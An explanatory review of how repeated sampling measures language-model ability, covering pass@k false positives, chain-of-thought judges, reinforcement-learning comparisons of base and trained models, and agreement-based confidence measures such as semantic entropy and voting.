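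False positives appeared across all the models, datasets and sampling methods in the study, and sampling more solutions did not reduce them. Pass@k was more vulnerable to them than other measures, as one would expect, since a single false positive in the pool counts as a success. But a solution can be a false positive because it skips an essential step, and the model may have had the right idea without writing it down, so a false positive is not necessarily a lucky guess.

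People cannot check thousands of draws per question, so Wen and colleagues used an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. They report that manual checks confirmed its reliability. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT for chain of thought), counts a draw as correct only if its answer is right and the judge accepts the steps that led to it. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, with c as the number of draws that meet both conditions. They introduced the measure to study what reinforcement learning does to a model, which the next section covers.

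### What the judges react to

CoT-Pass@K depends on the judge's ability to notice bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this ability by damaging solutions. They took 720 correct solutions to exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four altered copies of each. Three judges each rated every version three times with the original instructions, and each judge's majority verdict counted. The table shows how often each judge approved.

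| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning did not measurably affect any judge's verdicts. Changing the final answer greatly affected the verdicts of DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, but both approved more wrong answers when the reasoning agreed with them. Judges that followed the mathematics would approve fewer, because solutions whose reasoning agrees with the wrong answer contain more errors. The original judge approved most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning agreed with them.

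These results are worse for CoT-Pass@K than they first appear, because the measure compares each final answer with the key before the judge sees the solution. A judge that mainly detects wrong answers therefore adds almost nothing. To be useful, the judge must detect the errors in the second and third rows of the table.

A changed number may sometimes be harmless. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used it. On most of the benchmarks, the typical solution was also longer than 12,000 tokens, and a lenient human marker might also miss one wrong digit in a solution that long. These possibilities don't explain the judges' greater tolerance of consistent wrong answers.

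The audit did not include the strongest commercial models, but other evidence suggests that they have a similar weakness. Taşaltı and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sun and colleagues in which frontier models used as judges rated as flawless up to half of a set of solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 34 solutions that GPT-5.5 had accepted and an automatic answer checker had rejected. The checker was wrong in 18 cases and the answer key in six. GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted the other ten solutions, eight of which stopped partway through the reasoning without a final answer. However, Mittal and Arike, whom Taşaltı and colleagues also cite, found that judges are much better at detecting that a solution contains an error than at locating it.

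The audit also compared the measure with plain pass@k at k = 64. Requiring the judge's approval lowered the score by an average of 19.7 percentage points for older Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The judge rejected more than a third of the older models' correct answers, perhaps because the reasoning plainly failed to support them, so a large drop is some evidence of poor reasoning. A small drop is not evidence of good reasoning, because the newer models may guess less, or they may write more consistent text that the judge has no reason to reject.

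### Answers that arrive at the last moment

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, look for guesses without using a judge. They cut a solution off partway, let the same model complete it 128 times, and record the share of completions that reach the correct answer, which they call the potential of the partial solution. Repeating this at many points gives a curve of potential across the whole solution.

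If the reasoning contributes to the answer, the potential should rise as the solution progresses. In some correct solutions, it stays close to zero and jumps only at the end. The preceding text then did not make the right answer more likely, which suggests that the model guessed. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long, irrelevant argument, noted that the argument did not support the answer 80, and still answered 80, which was correct.

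The table shows how many correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems had such a late spike. It leaves out problems that a model always solved.

| Model | Correct solutions with a late spike |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 0% |

Bachmann and colleagues then applied the test to AIME 2025 and found that late spikes had strongly inflated pass@k for both Qwen2.5 models. The percentages in the table probably understate the effect of lucky answers on pass@k at large k. They cover all correct solutions, most of which come from problems the model solves often. At large k, pass@k depends on problems with only one or two successes, where the share of lucky answers should be higher.

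The test can be wrong in both directions. A late spike may also mean that the last step was hard for the model. In one solution by Qwen2.5-7B, the final jump came from simple arithmetic that the model usually got wrong. If a model picks the right formula by luck at the start of a solution, the rise would come early and the test would miss the lucky guess.

### Proofs and programs

Guessing is much less of a problem when the verifier checks the work itself. A formal proof checker examines every step, so a model can't pass by guessing a short answer, and a proof is valid even if the model found it by luck.

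*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, shows how formal verification differs from a language model's judgement. In one solution, QwQ-32B concluded that a system was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers. The puzzle contained a rule that allowed this conclusion, but the solution never cited it, so the formal verifier rejected the step. The language models that served as judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves. Formal verification requires translating the problem into a formal language first, which Wang, Yang and colleagues describe as a significant challenge for ordinary mathematics.

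Unit tests also check the program itself, so if it works, any faulty explanation the model wrote before it does no harm. But tests cover only some inputs, and a program that always prints "no" passes whenever every test expects "no". Wang, Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues, who found that with flawed tests, true accuracy fell as more computation went into sampling, because more and more of the programs that passed were wrong.

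Even a verified proof gives little information about how often the model can produce one. If one of 1,000 samples succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.003% to 0.56%.

### What repeated failure shows

In July 2020, the writer Gwern posted a maxim for users of GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." It was based on Gwern's experience that when GPT-3 seemed to fail at something, some prompt and settings nearly always worked in the end. The evidence on lucky answers qualifies the first half of the maxim, since a correct answer proves knowledge only if it is hard to guess.

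Failures do still provide some information. Setting the chance that n draws all fail, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate compatible with no successes at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n

| Draws, all wrong | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The limit still allows a high pass@k when k is large. At a success rate of 0.30%, another 1,000 draws would contain a correct answer 95% of the time. On a benchmark with hundreds of questions, the model may also, by chance, get every draw wrong on a few questions whose success rates exceed the limit.

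The limit applies only to the prompt and settings that produced the draws. Taşaltı and colleagues ran two Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 with a maximum output of about 16,000 tokens and obtained a pass@64 of 40%, which means that all 64 attempts failed on more than half of the problems. These failures occurred because the models ran out of tokens, and most of the attempts reached the maximum before stating an answer. With a maximum of about 65,000 tokens, pass@64 rose to 96.7%.

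The boundary of what a model can solve also depends on how it generates text. Ni and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill in the tokens in any order. They ran one such model, LLaDA-Instruct, 1,024 times per problem on HumanEval in free order, and again strictly from left to right with the same parameters. It solved 21.3% of the problems only from left to right and 0.6% only in free order. Someone who had tested only the free order would have placed about 35 of the 164 problems beyond the model's boundary.

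Giving a model part of a solution can also turn failure into success. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, describe a training method that adds the first half of a reference solution to the question. This substantially reduced the share of questions on which every draw failed. When they removed the hints, pass@8 fell by 27% for the smaller of the two models trained this way and by 11% for the larger. Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's solution was enough for a weaker model to solve problems it had previously failed. These results show that a model may lack only one step of a solution, but they are poor evidence that it already had the whole solution, because the hint may supply the missing step.

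### Knowledge that sampling does not reach

A model might also contain a fact and almost never state it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 factual questions. Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a recording artist's label or a book's author, topics chosen because the answers are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.

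The researchers then scored each distinct answer to a question in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it true when asked. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on separate questions to estimate from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. They defined the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-wrong answer pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

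One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma 2 9B answered BMW with a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Of the eight possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the model's probability of writing each answer ranked three correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. On average across the models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma.

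For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 draws was correct. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates for these questions by hand, and the probe then ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. Under a stricter test that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

This is good evidence that a thousand failures do not prove that the model lacks a fact, but the 9% should be interpreted cautiously. It is about one in six of the questions without a correct draw, and a probe that ranked answers at random would also sometimes put the right one first, more often when there were few candidates. The added answer was also the only candidate the model had not written, so the probe may have responded partly to that difference. Recognizing a name is also easier than recalling it, and a person who cannot think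 of an author may still pick the right one from a list.

A user who can only sample the model cannot get the hidden answers. A plurality vote over the 1,000 draws was right on 22.0% of the questions, and choosing the answer that the probe scored highest was right on 23.7%. The probe's accuracy rose to 32.0% when the correct answers were added by hand. The study covers short facts and fairly small models, so it does not show that whole solutions to mathematical problems are hidden in the same way.

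### Grading the evidence

A correct plurality is much stronger evidence of correct reasoning than a rare success. If 300 of 1,024 draws on an AIME problem give the right answer, uniform guessing cannot explain the result. The reasoning may still be flawed, because some errors reliably lead to the right answer. In many competition problems, a quantity reaches its maximum when two lengths are equal, and a solution that assumes this without proof gets the right number every time. The model may also have memorized the answer. Taşaltı and colleagues note that copies of AIME problems appear in public datasets within days of release.

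The following list runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

1. **One proof that a formal checker accepts.** The model can produce a correct proof with this prompt and these settings. How often it can do so remains uncertain.
2. **One program that passes its tests.** The model can produce a program that works on the tested inputs. Whether it works on others depends on how thorough the tests are.
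3. **A correct plurality where answers are hard to guess.** The model favours the right answer, and random guessing is not a plausible explanation. A flawed shortcut or a memorized answer still is.
4. **A rare correct answer, well above the rate of informed guessing.** The model makes some use of the question. Somebody has to read the solutions to find out whether any of the reasoning is sound.
5. **A correct plurality on one multiple-choice question.** With four options, a model with an arbitrary favourite is right a quarter of the time, so only accuracy over many questions is informative.
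6. **A rare correct answer at about the rate of guessing.** Without a check of the reasoning, it provides almost no evidence of ability.
7. **No correct answer in n draws.** The success rate is probably below 3/n for this prompt and these settings. The result does not show that the model lacks the knowledge or would fail under other conditions.

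## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

A correct answer that appears once in hundreds of samples is weak evidence of ability, but developers can train a model to give such answers more often. Researchers disagree about whether this training also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Most of the evidence comes from comparing answers sampled from the same model before and after training.

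### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives the model a question, draws a group of answers, and uses a verifier to score each one as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group:

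advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight draws is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong draw's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the update. Training can therefore reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a question even if the model never samples a correct answer to it during training. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so practice on easier problems may help it solve a harder one that it has always failed. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

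### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The versions without reinforcement learning were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. They drew 128 answers per question on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones, such as AIME 2024.

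The trained models did better with one draw, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 draws. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images, where the starting models already had some training as assistants.

An invented benchmark shows how the curves can cross. Before training, the model has a success rate of 0.3 on half the questions and 0.02 on the other half. Training raises the first rate to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.001.

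| k | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

The trained model is much more reliable on the easier half, but its success rate on the harder half has fallen by a factor of 20. The last row shows that it can still solve those harder questions, so a lower pass@100 does not mean the ability has disappeared.

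Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved at least once, to see whether training made any new ones solvable. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published excerpt from their LiveCodeBench results, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

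Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower values mean more predictable text. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical solutions. They conclude that training raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new reasoning.

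The perplexity test is weak support for this conclusion because it covers only two problems and because an average over a long solution can hide one decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. This fits the explanation that ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own samples, whereas distillation adds solutions from another model.

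### More training steps

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and tested it at several points during training. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256.

| Training steps | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
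| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on new Omni-MATH problems rose by 3.2 percentage points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, so poor generalization cannot fully explain the decline.

The base model did not always overtake the trained one within 256 draws. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three of the six also beat it on the new Omni-MATH problems, by at most 0.6 points. These results do not show whether the base model would overtake those models at a larger k.

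A run of 450 steps is weak evidence about much longer training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning on a larger scale could surpass the base model. Drawing 32 answers per question during training instead of eight raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side of the dispute. A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easy to hard, which could make correct draws on the hard problems less scarce. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on a hard one from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight with a correct draw would rise from 0.8% to 34%. Reinforcement could then raise the success rate further, even though the original model would almost never have solved the problem.

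### Whether lucky answers explain the crossing

Wen and colleagues argue that training on final answers also favours correct reasoning. With s, α, β and p as defined in the previous section, the average score of draws with sound reasoning exceeds the average of all draws by

α − p = (1 − s)(α − β)

Reinforcement learning makes sound reasoning more probable on average, although the verifier checks only the answer, as long as sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. The effect disappears if a flawed shortcut works just as often, or if the model never reasons soundly.

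On this view, plain pass@k can overstate the base model's ability, because a model with more varied wrong answers guesses the right one by luck more often. This risk is greatest on the AIME, where 1,024 uniform guesses per problem would solve about as many problems as the trained 7B model did. CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a judge to accept the reasoning, should exclude these lucky successes. But in the previous section's audit, the judge seldom detected damaged reasoning, so a trained model could score higher on this measure simply because its text looks more consistent.

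Manual checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that lucky guesses don't fully explain the base model's successes. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves kept a similar shape on the other 18. For problems with a success rate below 5%, they read the solutions that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of six such problems, not counting one ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model's rare successes relied on worse reasoning than the trained model's.

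Programming problems provide better evidence, because passing a set of unit tests by luck is much harder than guessing a three-digit number. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a small coding model with GRPO and tested it on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Pass@1 rose from 42.3% to 56.7%, while pass@256 fell from 91.5% to 85.6%. That fall is several times the margin of error, which is about one point, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain it.

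### What a rare success is worth

Users without a verifier cannot pick out one correct answer among 256 draws, so they have to rely on a single draw or a vote. Training helps with both if it makes the correct answer more common. On the new Omni-MATH problems, 150 steps of training raised the chance that a single draw was correct from 10.2% to 25.1%. These users would choose the trained model, even though its pass@256 was 0.8 points lower.

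The trained model may be the better choice even with a verifier, because it usually needs fewer draws to reach a correct answer. The base model has an advantage only for someone who can check answers easily, can run hundreds of draws, and cares about the hardest problems. Examples include people searching for formal proofs and developers planning further training, who have no correct answer to reinforce if the trained model no longer solves a question in any draw.

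### Why training can lose rare answers

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the losses to questions with success rates between about 0.2% and 10%. For such a question, 256 samples have a good chance of including a correct answer, but a training group of eight samples often has none.

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight has no correct draw |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
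| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

When every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the group does not directly reinforce those answers. Updates on other questions still change the shared parameters and concentrate probability on the model's usual approaches, which may make a rare correct approach even rarer. If that approach never appears in a training group, nothing raises its probability again.

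A rare correct answer may have few chances to appear during training, as Kim and colleagues' main experiment shows. Their program went through the training set twice and drew six answers per question each time, for a total of twelve. If the model's success rate on a question stayed at 1%, all twelve answers would be wrong 89% of the time.

As a remedy, Zhou draws eight answers from the original model before training on a question. If none is correct, the program keeps the model close to its original token probabilities on that question instead of applying the usual update. Zhou reports that this prevents most of the losses, but the measurements need independent confirmation. For ordinary GRPO, the tables list an average of 654 lost questions in the affected range but only 201 overall, which is impossible if the two figures count the same thing. Also, one of Zhou's GRPO runs lasted 1,000 steps,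 yet its pass@1 and pass@256 scores match those of Yue and colleagues' 150-step run to the decimal on both benchmarks. The arithmetic in the table above does not depend on any of these results.

### Questions lost and gained

A small change in pass@256 can hide larger gains and losses. Kim and colleagues therefore counted separately the questions that a model solved at least once in 256 draws only before training and those it solved only after. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 6.3% of questions only before GRPO training and 5.4% only after it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a net erosion of what the base model could solve.

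That average gives a 30-question exam the same weight as the 500 questions of MATH-500. Converting the percentages into numbers of questions changes the result:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen lost | Qwen gained | Llama lost | Llama gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 36 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
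| AIME 2026 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 630 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 50 |
| Average of the five percentages | | 6.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 10.4% |

Qwen gained slightly more questions than it lost. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gained more by either method, mostly on MATH-500. The AIME rows for Llama mean little, since making 256 uniform random guesses per question would solve about 23% of an AIME, and the trained model solved between 23% and 36% depending on the year.

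Some questions would switch between solved and unsolved even without any training. If a question has a success rate of 1 in 256, a pool of 256 draws has a 63% chance of containing a correct answer. Comparing two pools from the same model would therefore show the question as lost 23% of the time and as gained another 23%. The table does not include a second pool from the base model, which would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

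Kim and colleagues' method suggests the losses are avoidable. At regular intervals during training, it computes the update from slightly altered parameters, which steers the model towards parameter values where small changes do little harm. On MBPP, the method gave a pass@1 of 54.5% and a pass@256 of 89.6%. It recovered about two-thirds of the coverage that ordinary GRPO had lost, but its single-draw accuracy was 2.2 points lower than ordinary GRPO's.

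### Agents that search for information

An agent is limited by how many times it can use a tool in each run, as well as by the number of runs. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASS@(k, T), the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of tool use. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need one search for the director's name and another for their nationality. If it doesn't already know the name, repeating a run limited to one search will not help much.

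The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search a small set of paragraphs, using 200 questions and groups of eight runs. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate worked demonstrations on the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 runs, with up to five searches per run for the search tasks.

| Task | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement | Gained by reinforcement | Lost by reinforcement |
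|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the original model scored 36.3% with one run and the trained model scored 33.5%. The trained model overtook the original at around k = 4, and its lead then grew, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend what an agent is able to solve when a task requires a chain of searches.

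The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. Combining both search tasks gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But all the results for the trained agent come from one training run. The mathematics row is also weak evidence about earlier results on mathematical training, because this training included no mathematics.

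Zhai and colleagues claim that the trained agent solves questions that the original could not solve with any number of runs, but 64 failures cannot establish that because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%. Their analysis also suggests that training changed probabilities instead of creating new strategies. Both versions gained little from more than two rounds of search, and they seemed to differ mainly in how they used the information they found.

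This experiment may have avoided the usual loss at large k because the agent's searches stayed varied after training. On the dependent searches, 64 runs contained an average of 40 different sequences of search queries before training and 46 after. The model trained by imitation used only 15, and it lost seven questions while gaining three.

### What the comparison depends on

Sampling settings can make a model seem to have lost more solutions in training than it has. Suppose training raises the top token's probability from 60% to 96% and leaves an alternative with 3%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 then keeps only the top token, so solutions that begin with the alternative can't be sampled, even though the model still gives them some probability. Comparing the models without top-p sampling would show whether this matters in practice.

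Temperature similarly affects the comparison, since training usually makes a model's output less varied at the same setting. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, from 0.6 to 0.9 on one benchmark, until its output was about as unpredictable as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model remained ahead. Loss of variety at a fixed temperature therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. A stricter comparison would use the best temperature for each model at each k.

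The crossing curves are good evidence that much of the improvement on mathematics and programming benchmarks comes from questions the model could already solve occasionally. Large pools of answers from a base model can therefore reveal abilities that training might make reliable, but they poorly predict how reliable those abilities will become. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, the base model solved 69.1% of new Omni-MATH problems within 256 draws, but none of the six trained models got more than 28.1% right on a single draw.

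The curves leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can produce a useful new ability. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. Its success rate on the whole task is about one in a million, so 1,024 draws would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter tasks raised the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate on the whole task would rise to 36%. The trained model would have learned no new kind of step, but it could do a task that the original would almost never complete.

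## Agreement between answers when there is no answer key

The comparisons of trained and untrained models all relied on a verifier. Most questions that people ask a language model have no verifier, so users can only see how far the draws agree. Researchers have tested whether the level of agreement matches the chance of being right, for example whether an answer given by nine draws out of ten has a 90% chance of being correct. They have done this with repeated draws from one model and with answers from several models.

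### Vote share and entropy

The simplest measure of agreement is vote share, the fraction of draws that give the most common answer. Entropy takes every answer in the pool into account:

H = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of draws that give answer a. Entropy is zero when all draws agree and rises as they spread over more answers.

| Votes for each answer, out of ten | Vote share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
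| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

The fourth pool is a tie, and in the fifth the leading answer has five times as many votes as any other, but entropy is higher in the fifth. Entropy measures how widely the answers vary, and they can vary widely even when one answer has a large lead.

### Turning a vote share into a confidence

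Suppose a model is asked ten times for the year of a treaty and answers 1912 eight times. To estimate how often answers with a vote share of 0.8 are correct, an evaluator needs the model's results on similar questions with known answers. This invented record of such results covers 400 questions, each asked ten times.

| Votes for the winning answer | Questions | Average vote share | Winning answer correct |
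|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 80 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 6 or 7 | 80 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 8 or 9 | 100 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 10 | 140 | 1.00 | 90% |

The answer 1912 falls in the third row, so the evaluator should be about 67% confident in it, not 80%. With 100 questions in that row, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 67% are right about 67% of the time. To test this, evaluators group answers by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For the raw vote shares above, it is 13.4 percentage points. The corrected scores were set to match this record, so only new questions can test them. The correction applies only to the same model, settings and kind of question. For example, at a temperature near zero, almost every vote share is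 1, however inaccurate the model is.

A confidence score can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC.

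### Grouping answers by meaning

Vote share and entropy depend on counting matching answers, but sentences rarely match word for word. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The method is meant to detect confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes says KRAS G12D.

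The method has three steps:

1. Draw ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Ask a language model whether each answer implies another and the other implies it, given the question. If both hold, put the two answers in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups. If the token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the draws, which worked about as well.

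Suppose four of ten sampled answers are "KRAS G12C", two are "It targets KRAS G12C", one is "The G12C mutant of KRAS" and three are "KRAS G12D". The entropy is 1.28 if each wording counts as a separate answer, but 0.61 if the answers are grouped by meaning, which splits them seven to three.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. These models are now old, and the self-check seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

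They also adapted the method to longer texts and tested it on 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written. For each claim, a program generated questions that the claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and checked whether those answers agreed with the claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can mistakenly separate equivalent answers. Asked when a television service was launched, the model gave both a full date and the year alone, and the method counted them as different answers although both were correct. A more serious problem is that an error the model repeats in every draw has an entropy of zero, so the method misses it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* says semantic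 entropy can readily be used as a safety gate in clinical workflows, but such a gate would let through any medical misconception that the model repeats consistently.

### Polling for the truth

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling makes answers more truthful. They refer to five benchmarks in their abstract but describe four, all with yes/no or true/false questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) supplied 35 expert-level questions. The other three had 100 questions each: BoolQ on general facts, Com2Sense on whether everyday scenarios make sense, and a new set on events after the models' training data ended. Five open-weight models answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures. The table compares the average accuracy of single answers with the accuracy of a vote over 25 answers at a temperature of 1.

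| Model | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27% → 29% | 61% → 61% | not reported | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% → 12% | 74% → 80% | 63% → 39% | 50% → 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% → 9% | 80% → 80% | 65% → 41% | 49% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% → 25% | 75% → 77% | 52% → 28% | 50% → 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% → 20% | 70% → 70% | 76% → 77% | 52% → 52% |

Voting took 25 times as much computation as a single answer but brought no consistent gain, and pooling 125 votes from all five models didn't change that. With only 100 questions, the measured accuracy of each voting result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the experiment cannot rule out a small benefit.

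The large drops on Com2Sense are hard to explain. For GPT-OSS-20B, single answers must have been right at least 39% of the time on the questions that the vote got wrong. The winner of such a close vote should often change between one set of 25 draws and another, but on Com2Sense it differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The single answers and the votes may therefore not come from the same draws, so these drops are only weak evidence that voting does harm.

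On HLE, every model did much worse than a coin toss. The exam's makers tested questions on leading models and kept those that the models failed, which favours yes/no questions that models tend to get wrong. Voting cannot help on such questions, or on questions about future events if the models have no useful information about them.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried a rule called Surprisingly Popular, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predict. Suppose 80% of a crowd wrongly believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicts that 95% will agree. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. Philadelphia's 80% share is below the average prediction of 92%, so the rule correctly rejects it. The rule needs an informed minority that expects to be outvoted, which was rare among the models. The models predicted each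 other's votes fairly accurately, but their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was true.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their experiment supports. Yes/no questions are among the least favourable settings for a plurality vote, because every error goes to the same wrong answer, yet they call these questions the most favourable setting for polling. They also attribute the success of aggregation in mathematics to verifiers, although Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K by voting without a verifier.

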